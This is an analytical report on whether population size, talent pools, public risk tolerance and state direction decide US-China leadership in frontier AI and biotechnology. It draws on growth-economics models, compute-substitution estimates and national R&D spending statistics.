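# Population, talent and state direction in frontier AI and biotechnology: what the evidence shows

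## The claims about scale, risk and state direction, and what would test them

The United States and China compete in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, and officials in both countries connect these fields with national security. The *frontier* is the most capable AI models, or the newest kinds of medicine and biological technique, that exist anywhere at a given time. Investors, scholars and government commissions have argued since the late 2010s over which country will lead at the frontier and what will decide it.

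One popular view is that the country with the most people, the most scientists, a public at ease with risk and a centralised state will lead in frontier AI and biotechnology. That view combines four claims: that more people and more scientists bring leadership, that a public which accepts risk lets a country move faster, that a centralised state can steer these fields at will, and that states are already racing each other in them. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

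### The claims and their critics

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who once headed Google's business in China and now invests in start-ups there, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that a country needs many competent engineers more than it needs a few geniuses, as Fortune's reviewer (2018) summarised the book. Most practitioners already know the algorithms, he told IEEE Spectrum in *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, so the advantage now goes to speed, execution, capital and data. In a talk reported in *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (Barrett, 2018), Lee listed China's population first among its advantages. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt wrote in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020) that China's 1.4 billion people create "an unparalleled pool of data and talent".

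Population matters to this argument as a source of both data and workers, and the objections differ. A reviewer of Lee's book at Portside pointed out that data has diminishing returns, since one more picture of a cat helps a system that has seen a million pictures far more than one that has seen a billion. Allison and Schmidt themselves supply the counter-argument about workers. They think that in the most advanced work "the brightest 0.0001 percent of individuals make the difference", and that the United States can recruit them from the whole world while China draws almost entirely on its own citizens. Their percentage comes to about 7,700 people worldwide and 1,400 in China. This argument still depends on numbers, but on how many people a country can attract rather than how many live there.

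A weaker version of the claim is that scale gets a country into the competition but does not determine how it ranks. A writer in American Affairs argues that only the United States and China can bring together talent, data, energy and computing equipment on the scale that frontier AI now requires. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai were more sceptical, concluding in a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that "there is no one formula" for working out who is winning.

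Lee is also a main source for the claim about risk. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, he calls the Chinese government "techno-utilitarian" because it lets companies launch a technology and corrects course as problems appear, whereas Western countries want to debate privacy, safety and bias first. He gives the example of self-driving trucks. If American truckers' unions persuade the government to delay testing while Chinese firms put trucks on the road, the Chinese firms collect more data, use it to improve their software, and reduce any American head start. Allison and Schmidt describe Chinese law, policy and public attitudes to privacy as "green lights".

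These writers treat what the public tolerates, what regulators permit and what funding agencies will risk money on as one thing, though each can change without the others. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, complains about slow and unpredictable regulation. It also complains that funders have become less tolerant of failure and so push researchers towards safe, incremental projects, but neither complaint is about public fear.

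Politicians and executives use the risk claim to argue that regulation must not slow American firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republicans, Democrats and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In an op-ed summarised by CSET, Helen Toner of CSET called the underlying fear overblown because Chinese developers lagged behind and relied heavily on American research. She disputed that a slowdown would cost the United States its lead, but her argument leaves open whether regulation causes one. It also depends on how wide the gap was when she wrote.

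*State direction* means a government choosing technical goals and steering money, people or firms towards them by plan, subsidy, procurement or order. NSCEB's commissioners say that China is gaining ground through "aggressive and carefully coordinated state-led initiatives". Allison and Schmidt write that President Xi Jinping set dated targets, the government named five companies as national champions in AI, and cities competed to meet performance goals. A writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says China is distinctive in having a plan to spread AI through industry, backed by incentives and sanctions. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* contrasts an American "lawyerly society" with a Chinese "engineering state" that can concentrate resources on monumental tasks. Popular accounts go further, such as Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*,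 which says Chinese developers are closing the gap "at the behest of" the Communist Party.

Lee himself is more careful. He told an audience at the Asia Society that China's policies are not "top-down reform agendas" and that they create the conditions for cities and local governments to act, according to Asia Society's *Dr. Kai Fu Lee*. According to ndion's account of his book, he also concedes that the approach can waste and misallocate resources, though he still thinks it gives China an advantage. Imbrie and colleagues worried that a surge of state money would distort the market and inflate a bubble. An article in *Foreign Affairs*, cited here from Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, argues the opposite of the claim, listing the centralised economy among the obstacles to wide adoption of AI in China.

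Much of this dispute is about the words "at will". It is a modest claim that a government can help a field along, and NSCEB's commissioners clearly believe it of their own government: they ask Congress for at least $15 billion over five years and a national coordination office. In a later press release, NSCEB (2026) accused China of adopting the strategies in the commission's own plan. The claim that a government can choose a goal in an uncertain science and reliably reach it is much stronger, and much easier to refute.

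NSCEB's commissioners write, "We are in a race to win the biotechnology future", and Allison and Schmidt call AI "a race the United States can and must win". Williams (2025) finds the same outlook in Beijing, quoting Xi on the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". Strictly, a *technology race* requires not only rivalry but also that two or more states each speed up work because they expect another to get there first.

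By that standard, several authors doubt that a race exists, at least towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list prominent Americans and official bodies that call for such a race, but do not themselves think one is under way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the harsher view that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction, and that the actual race is between companies, most of them American. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the framing to ideas that caught on among US policymakers, chiefly that AGI would come soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China is not obviously trying, at least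 in public, to be the first to build an AI far beyond human ability, but may feel compelled to try if enough people in the United States insist that there is a race, so a claim that was false at first could become true because people made it.

### What it means to lead

*Pace* is how fast the world's frontier moves, and *lead* is how far one country is ahead of another. If two rival countries each double their research effort and the doubling works equally well in both, the frontier moves faster and neither gains on the other. If the leading country instead cuts off its rival's supply of a vital component, its lead probably grows, but the pace may fall because fewer people can work at full strength. Lee's remark that the United States is ahead in self-driving vehicles but China is "moving at a faster trajectory" is about a shrinking lead, and a follower can catch up quickly without moving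 the frontier at all.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into use across an economy, as distinct from its invention. Lee's case rests on this distinction. He told Barrett's audience that the contest was over who could implement faster and better, and that inventing better no longer decided it. Allison and Schmidt accept this logic but give the advantage to China only if the coming decade is one of implementation, and to the United States if it depends on breakthroughs. It is therefore partly a misreading to treat Lee's book as a prediction about who will build the best models. His premise that the age of discovery was over, written four years before the release of ChatGPT, can itself be tested. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* describes deployment as "fairly independent of development", so a country that does little frontier research can still use AI widely.

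Forecasts that ignore these distinctions are hard to score. *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding) records Schmidt's 2017 prediction that China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025. The 2020 essay predicted that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five more years, in a discussion mostly about applying AI. In November 2024, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024), he said that the United States was falling behind in developing more powerful AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been talking about different things.

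"Size" can also mean three different things. A country's population is its inhabitants. Its *research capacity* is its trained researchers, research money, laboratories and equipment taken together, and a populous country can have little of it. Its *talent pool* is the smaller group of people able to do research at or near the frontier. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang mean this last group when they call competition in AI models "a proxy competition for talent" in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). The size of the pool depends on how people are counted. Their study, as EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes it, looked at where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had studied and where they worked. Someone with a degree from Beijing and a job in California belongs to China's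 pool by training and to America's by workplace.

### Why two countries cannot settle a causal question

The first three of the four claims are causal, so each is about a *counterfactual*: what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same. For example, the claim that China's population put it ahead in some field means that a China with fewer people but the same schools, government and income would have done worse at the same date. Nobody can observe that smaller China, so researchers have to find a credible stand-in for it.

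The tempting stand-in is the United States, and it is a bad one. The two countries differ in population, but also in income per person, universities, immigration, law, capital markets and access to advanced chips. Imagine, very crudely, that the gap between them in some field were a plain sum:

gap = *a* × people + *b* × risk acceptance + *c* × state direction + *d* × capital + *e* × chips

Each named quantity is the difference between the two countries, and each letter is the unknown strength of that factor. One comparison gives one equation with five unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of values fit. If China trails, population and planning may have no effect, or they may help a great deal but be outweighed by a shortage of chips. If China leads, either planning or population could explain the result.

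Comparing more countries helps separate the possible causes, but few countries have large populations, and each has its own history. Studying a single country over time has a similar problem, because a government that launches a plan usually also raises spending and opens universities in the same years, while the country gets richer. The two countries also aren't independent cases, because scientists move between them, researchers in each read the other's papers, and each government reacts to what it thinks the other is doing.

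### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economists can use theory to work out what follows from assumptions about how the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and the stock of existing knowledge. This can expose hidden premises. For example, if ideas crossed borders instantly and everyone could use them, extra scientists in one country would raise the pace everywhere and give that country no lead. Theory alone cannot establish how fast ideas do cross borders, or how large any effect is.

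National counts of spending, graduates, papers, AI models or approved drugs measure how much of something a country has and whether it is growing. They are essential for checking the factual part of a claim, such as whether a country has more scientists, but alone they are nearly useless for testing the causal part. They also depend on definitions, such as who is included in the talent pool.

The closest substitute for a missing counterfactual is a *natural experiment*, an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor for some people or places and not for others. Suppose a political upheaval drives scientists out of some university departments but not others. The affected departments fall from 100 papers a year to 80, while the unaffected ones rise from 100 to 110. A simple before-and-after comparison would give a loss of 20 papers a year, but a researcher using the natural experiment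 would estimate 30, assuming that the affected departments would otherwise have grown too. That assumption may be wrong, because the unaffected departments may have grown by hiring the exiles, and the estimate would then overstate the loss to science as a whole. Even a good estimate for one discipline in one decade may not apply to a whole country or to AI today.

Surveys record what people told pollsters on a given date. Differences in wording, translation and sampling make countries hard to compare, and people who are hopeful about AI may not be willing to bear a particular harm from it. Even a perfect survey would only partly test the claim about risk, because someone must still show that the attitude changed a decision, and that the decision changed the pace of development or a country's lead.

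Case histories let a historian trace how a decision led to its result. One documented success proves that a state can direct a technology to a chosen goal, and one documented failure by a government with full authority and ample money disproves the claim that states can do so at will. But individual cases don't show how often state direction succeeds, and the famous ones are a skewed sample because people write more books about successes such as the moon landings than about programmes that petered out.

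Policy evaluations come closer to measuring the odds of success. They typically compare firms that received a subsidy with similar firms that did not. But officials may pick firms that were going to do well anyway, which makes the subsidy look more effective than it was. If they pick well-connected firms instead, the comparison can understate the effect. Such a study can also miss effects on the rest of the economy, such as when a subsidised firm hires scientists away from a rival.

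Whether states are racing depends on what they do and what they intend. Official documents and budgets show what a government announced and funded, but motive is harder to establish, and more so for some governments than others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars must infer intent from public messages and successive revisions of rules. A secret programme would leave little trace in the official record, and an ambitious plan may have little money behind it.

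### Chips and patients

The answers for AI and biotechnology need not be the same. Training a frontier AI model takes capital and *compute*, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. The value of additional engineers depends on this hardware. Where chips are scarce, another thousand engineers may add little, or may add a good deal if they find ways to use fewer chips. The public's attitude to risk may matter more when models are used, or in local disputes over data centres, than in training.

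A new medicine faces different obstacles, because its developer must test it in patients, in stages that take years, and then persuade a regulator that the benefits outweigh the harms. Population size affects this process directly, as it does not in AI, because a larger country has more patients to enrol in trials. Tolerance of risk also has a direct effect, because the regulator decides how much evidence a firm needs before the first human dose and before sale. A government can rewrite the rules for trials on its own authority, but ordering a chip factory to make a chip will not work if its engineers do not yet know how to make it.

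The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) attributes much of America's trouble in biotechnology to obstacles that come after discovery, including regulation, finance and a lack of plants for scaling up production. It also expects AI to cut the time needed to design a molecule from years to days or months. If it is right, AI and biotechnology will share more inputs than they do now, and recruiting patients, running trials and getting regulatory approval will take up a larger share of the time needed to develop a new drug.

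## What economic theory predicts about population, talent and new ideas

Growth economists have long argued that more people produce more technology. Their argument rests on the *nonrivalry* of ideas, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it intact for everyone else. Any number of families can bake from the same recipe, for example, and working out the recipe takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A larger population therefore gets more out of each invention, and it also contains more people who might invent something.

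### Kremer's model and its two tests

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a model of nearly all of human history. He assumes that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice the population then makes twice the inventions:

growth rate of technology = g × p

Here p is population and g is research productivity per person. Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology feeds more people and does not make each of them richer. On a fixed amount of land, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much extra workers add. An invention raises income per person for a while, population grows, and income falls back to where it was. For this to happen population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.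 If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. Together the two assumptions give

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

so the more people there are, the faster their number grows.

Kremer checked this against estimates of world population for 38 dates from one million BC to 1990. In the year 1, there were about 170 million people, and the population was growing by roughly 0.06 percent a year. In 1960, there were 3 billion, and it was growing by 2 percent a year. Across the whole series, each extra billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster. If technology had advanced at a speed unrelated to population, that figure should have been zero.

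Hanson (2000) points out that the prehistoric figures come from estimates that never passed peer review and cite no sources. This matters less because Kremer gets almost the same slope (0.54) using only the data after 200 BC. Since about 1970, population growth has fallen below the line. Kremer attributes this to rising incomes, which lead people to have fewer children, so he does not count it as evidence against the link between people and inventions. A more basic worry is that there is only one world, and many things besides population sped up over its history, so the effect of population is hard to isolate.

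His other test avoids this problem by comparing places that had no contact. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea flooded the land bridges and isolated several populations until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the largest land mass, which could support the most people, should have advanced furthest.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
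|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Americas had cities and calendars but lagged behind the Old World, and mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24.

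This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is tiny. The regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. If the largest regions happened to have the best conditions for farming, the ranking would be the same without any effect of population. The model also predicts the densities less well than the ranking. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World's density, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure.

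### The idea production function

Kremer's equation is a special case of a more general one, which Charles Jones proposed in the 1990s as an amendment to Paul Romer's 1990 theory of growth:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the amount that researchers add to it each year. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets their productivity. The exponent λ measures how the number of new ideas changes with the number of researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work, and above 1, they help each other. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find. If it is negative, new ideas are harder to find because earlier researchers have already found the easy ones.

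Romer's version sets both exponents to 1. Dividing by A then gives a growth rate of θ × L, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate for ever. Jones objected that this doesn't match the record after the Second World War, when population kept rising but productivity growth held steady or fell. He proposed a φ below 1. The growth rate becomes θ × L^λ / A^(1−φ), and with a fixed number of researchers it fades as A piles up in the denominator. It stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps growing, in which case it settles at

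long-run growth rate of ideas = λ × n / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers.

Kremer combined his historical evidence with productivity growth of 2 percent a year and population growth of 1 percent, and got φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. With those values, a one-off doubling of the number of researchers more than doubles the growth rate at first. Growth then falls back to 2 percent, but technology ends up four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. A larger research force thus raises the level of technology permanently but its growth rate only temporarily. In Jones (2022), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort times a measure of how strongly ideas yield increasing returns. Jones argues that the United States has grown faster than that for more than fifty years because of gains that cannot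 continue indefinitely, including more schooling and a rising share of the world's resources in research. He concludes that growth at the frontier could slow markedly.

A φ below 1 is one way of saying that ideas are getting harder to find, a phrase from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of people working on it. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Keeping up that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity is less than an eighteenth of what it was. The paper also reports sharp declines across a range of industries, products and firms, and the research blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that reached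 the same conclusion outside the United States.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant proportional growth as the benchmark. Suppose a team adds 10 units a year to a technology, first when it stands at 100 and later when it stands at 1,000. Annual growth falls from 10% to 1%, so the team's research productivity on this definition falls by 90%, even though it adds as much each year as before.

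AI shows the same pattern, but faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the Jones equation to algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less compute to train to a given standard. They estimate from earlier work that efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the leading laboratories' research staff and computing chips. Research productivity in AI, on Bloom's definition, has therefore fallen by about two thirds a year. These figures are rough because headcounts mix researchers with other employees and the laboratories publish little about their spending.

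### Why more researchers need not mean a lead

These equations assume a stock of ideas that anyone who can read can use. Kremer states that his model does not imply that populous countries advance faster, so long as technology can spread between countries, even after a very long delay. He writes that Belgium is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology that other countries invented. Although Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), it draws on the inventions of at least as many people.

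An example shows how much the delay matters. Suppose country X has four times as many researchers as country Y, all equally good, so X produces 80 percent of the world's new ideas and Y produces 20 percent. Each country uses its own ideas at once and receives the other's a year later. If the world's stock of ideas grows by 5 percent a year, X has last year's stock plus 4 percent and Y has last year's stock plus 1 percent. X's lead is about 3 percent, and it stays at that level because both countries grow at the same rate.

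The same delay gives X a larger lead in a field that moves quickly. If the stock triples every year, as algorithmic efficiency in AI has roughly done, a one-year delay puts X 86 percent ahead, or nearly seven months. A six-month delay cuts the lead to about three and a half months. The lead would be larger if X gained an advantage by building on its newest ideas before Y saw them, and smaller if researchers moved from X to Y. On this theory, a country's lead depends on how slowly its discoveries spread abroad as well as on how many people it has. Whatever the delay, the extra researchers in X speed up the frontier for both countries.

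A larger population may not raise a country's own output of ideas. Kremer (1993) noted the low research productivity of China and India and suggested that people invent more as they get richer. If so, population growth that lowers income per person adds potential inventors but makes each one less likely to invent. On his estimates, though, total invention falls only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income, which seems unlikely.

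### How many exceptional people a large country has

Perhaps a few extraordinary researchers matter most, and a country of 1.4 billion people will have more of them than a country of 340 million. How many more depends on how ability varies.

Suppose that research ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same average and the same standard deviation, a measure of spread, in both countries. "Ability" here means what people can do after their schooling and training, not what they were born with. About one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the average. Since the same share of people exceeds any given threshold in both countries, the larger country has 1.4 billion / 340 million ≈ 4.1 times as many people above it.

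| Threshold (standard deviations above the average) | People above it, of 1.4 billion | People above it, of 340 million | Rise in the smaller country's average that makes the counts equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,890,000 | 459,000 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 44,300 | 10,800 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 400 | 97 | 0.28 |

Quadrupling a population quadruples the number of very able people but barely raises the expected ability of the best individual, because the bell curve thins out so fast. The expected maximum of n independent draws from a bell curve is close to the level that a share of about 0.56/n of the population exceeds. This is 6.14 standard deviations above the average for the larger country and 5.91 for the smaller. The gap of about 0.23 standard deviations would be three or four points on a test scaled like an IQ test.

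For the same reason, a small shift in the average can cancel a large advantage in numbers. At a threshold of 4 standard deviations, raising the smaller country's average by 0.35 standard deviations gives it as many people above the threshold as the larger country has. The shift needed is roughly the natural logarithm of the population ratio divided by the threshold, here 1.42 / 4. At the one-in-a-million level that Allison and Schmidt thought decisive, it is about 0.29. Better schooling could produce such a shift. At the threshold of 4, a standard deviation about 10 percent larger would have the same effect.

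The smaller country could close the gap by admitting about 33,600 people above that threshold, or one for every 10,000 inhabitants. If they all came from the larger country, 16,800 would be enough, because each move would also reduce the larger country's total by one.

The counts assume that ability follows a bell curve out to six standard deviations, but there is little evidence that any human ability does. Research probably takes several abilities, which a single scale cannot capture. The counts also include children and pensioners, and they assume that everyone had the same chance to learn. If only a quarter of the people in the larger country had that chance, its advantage would disappear. Jones uses the phrase "finding new Einsteins" for the opposite process, in which the world gains talented researchers it had missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women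 out of invention.

Even if ability follows a bell curve, research output may not. Suppose the number of researchers whose output exceeds some level falls with the square of that level, so that one in a hundred produces at least ten times as much as the least productive. If the larger country has four times as many researchers, its best researcher would then typically be about twice as productive as the smaller country's best, a much bigger difference than 0.23 standard deviations suggests.

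### When researchers need compute

The idea production function counts only researchers. A researcher in AI also needs compute to run experiments, and in biotechnology needs laboratories and patients. The usual way to add a further input is to replace L with a combined measure of research effort, F, which has a *constant elasticity of substitution*:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

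K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The two inputs are good substitutes when σ is above 1 and poor ones when it is below 1. As σ approaches 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and can produce nothing without it.

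The table gives equal weight to both inputs (γ = 0.5) and compares two countries that each have four times as many researchers as a reference country whose effort is set to 1. The figures are illustrative.

| σ | Four times the researchers, same compute | Four times the researchers, a quarter of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 0.30 |

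If researchers and compute are good substitutes, a country with plenty of engineers can make up for a shortage of chips. If they are poor substitutes, the country falls well behind, and hiring more engineers barely helps. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and compute fixed at the reference level, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI laboratories. It used 27 observations of staff, pay, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If the laboratories responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58.

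Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory could run, because a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best current model, and those models keep growing. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

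The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as an experiment, which cannot be settled with the available data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the near-frontier regression, which must explain part of its almost perfect fit. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. That is hard to reconcile with the one-third assumption, although the two sources may separate research from training differently. The high estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute.

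Later work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings inconclusive and list no other estimate. They suggest that laboratories could randomly vary the amount of labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks in AI research are poor substitutes for one another, and leaves compute for experiments out of the model.

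Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, borrows an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, where it is 0.7 for labour and capital. At about that value, with equal weights on researchers and compute, unlimited researchers could speed up AI software progress only about sixfold if compute stayed fixed. The note considers this implausibly low. It argues that laboratories can learn from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed over the past decade even though training runs have grown so fast that the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. It puts σ for AI research between about 0.83 and 1, which would allow a speed-up of thirtyfold or more.

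His argument depends on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also treats this as the central question. If the lessons carry over, a country with many researchers and few chips can still make progress.

In the same note, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster the field would move if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the typical one. The median answer was six times. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a laboratory short of compute has more to gain from choosing its researchers well than from hiring more of them, because in the table above, quadrupling the number of researchers at most slightly more than doubles research effort.

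AI may eventually make a laboratory's research labour depend far more on its compute than on the size of the population it recruits from. If an AI system could do everything a human researcher does, Whitfill and Wu write, a laboratory's research labour would be its human staff plus as many copies of the system as its compute could run. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would begin to sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of AI test results, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they think this figure is rising.

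## National counts of research spending, scientists and AI authors

In economists' models of research, a country's output of ideas depends on how many researchers it has and how much money and equipment they can use. Government statisticians count both, and several groups of scholars have counted AI researchers individually. China now ranks first on many of these measures, but a small change in definition reverses the ranking on some.

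### Research spending

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated in March 2026 that China had overtaken the United States in spending on research and development (R&D). In 2024, China spent $1.028 trillion and the United States $1.009 trillion, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*. China's share of world spending rose from 5 percent in 2000 to 30 percent in 2024, while the American share fell from 39 to 29 percent. The Washington think tank ITIF calculates that Chinese spending has grown by more than 12 percent a year after inflation since 2004, over three times the American rate.

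China's lead is only 2 percent, and it depends on how statisticians convert yuan to dollars. They use *purchasing power parity* (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. If the same goods cost 350 yuan in China and $100 in the United States, PPP treats 3.5 yuan as one dollar, even if the exchange rate is 7 yuan to the dollar. *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts spending in 2025 at 3.93 trillion yuan, which implies about 3.63 trillion in 2024. The table converts the 2024 figure in three ways, using the OECD's comparisons with the United States.

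| Yuan treated as equal to one dollar | Basis | China's spending in 2024 | As a share of US spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3.5 | PPP for 2024 | $1.03 trillion | 102% |
| 4 | PPP from the 2020 benchmark | $0.91–0.96 trillion | 90–95% |
| about 7.2 | market exchange rate | $0.50 trillion | about 50% |

Chinese and American research spending would be equal at 3.6 yuan to the dollar. The OECD warns that its PPP rates are for the whole economy, not for research, and that new price surveys may change them a good deal. Local services are much cheaper in China than in America, but imported equipment is not. Suppose half of China's research money went on local salaries and supplies, which the PPP rate of 3.5 converts fairly, and half on equipment at world prices. China's spending would then be about three quarters of America's. If Chinese scientists' salaries were unusually low compared with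 other Chinese prices, the 3.5 rate would instead understate China's spending.

The market exchange rate is no better for this purpose, because it undervalues local salaries. Xinhua's report, which converts at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, ranks China second in the world in R&D spending, so the Chinese government claims a lower rank than the OECD gives it. The OECD scheduled revised estimates for 30 September 2026 and official 2025 spending figures for March 2027. The American total for 2024 is an estimate, and a 2 percent revision to either country's figure would be enough to reverse their order.

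*Research intensity* is R&D spending as a share of national income. It needs no currency conversion because both amounts are in the same currency. The table shows it alongside total spending and spending per inhabitant, which is calculated from rounded population figures.

| | R&D spending, 2024 (PPP, billions of dollars) | Research intensity | Spending per inhabitant (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
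| China | 1,028 | 2.7% | 730 |
| United States | 1,009 | 3.4% | 2,970 |
| European Union | 612 | 2.1% | 1,360 |
| Japan | 234 | 3.6% | 1,890 |
| Germany | 193 | 3.1% | 2,300 |
| South Korea | 162 | 5.1% | 3,100 |

China has four times as many people as the United States and spends about a quarter as much on research per person, so its total matches the American one. In 2025 its research spending rose to 2.8 percent of GDP, which Xinhua ranks twelfth in the world. If China spent the same share of its present GDP as South Korea does, it would spend about $1.9 trillion a year. South Korea could do little to match that by raising its own share. A country's total is its population multiplied by its research spending per person, which depends on how rich the country is and how much it chooses to spend.

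China spends a smaller share of its R&D money than the United States on *basic research*, which seeks new knowledge without a particular use in view. The share was 7.2 percent in China in 2025, according to Berliner Zeitung's *3,93 Billionen Yuan für Forschung*, and 14.6 percent in the United States in 2024, according to the National Science Board. Because total R&D spending is almost equal at PPP, China spends roughly half as much on basic research as the United States does. It is catching up. Its basic research budget grew by 13.3 percent in 2025, against 8.2 percent for R&D as a whole. These figures are uncertain, however, because they depend on how firms and universities classify their own work. Changes to the American questionnaires before 2010 are enough to make small movements in the older US figures meaningless.

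Firms carry out 77 percent of R&D in both countries. This suggests that Chinese R&D is not run mainly from state laboratories, though the figure combines private and state-owned firms. Berliner Zeitung reports that China's public spending on science and technology was 1.32 trillion yuan in 2025, two thirds of it from local governments. That fits Kai-Fu Lee's description of a system in which cities and provinces take much of the action.

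Rich democracies direct research too. In 2025, about 66 percent of government R&D budgets in OECD countries went to specific goals such as health, defence or energy, rather than to general university funds and research councils, according to IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026). After inflation, government R&D budgets fell by 2.7 percent across the OECD in 2025 and by 7.8 percent in the United States.

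By contrast, R&D spending by 60 of the world's biggest corporate spenders, which the OECD tracks, rose by 13.9 percent after inflation in the year to the first half of 2026, IT-Online reports. Spending rose by 23 percent at software and computer services firms but by only 2 percent at life sciences firms. It grew fastest at Nvidia, Meta and Samsung. If this continues, total R&D spending will increasingly track AI budgets, and a country could climb the ranking while its biotechnology research does not grow.

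### Doctorates, papers and patents

National totals of scientists are hard to compare because governments define scientists differently. The broadest American count in the National Science Board's survey is 37 million workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, including nurses, carpenters and farmers. About 10 million of them, or 27 percent, work in science and engineering occupations, which include computer support staff.

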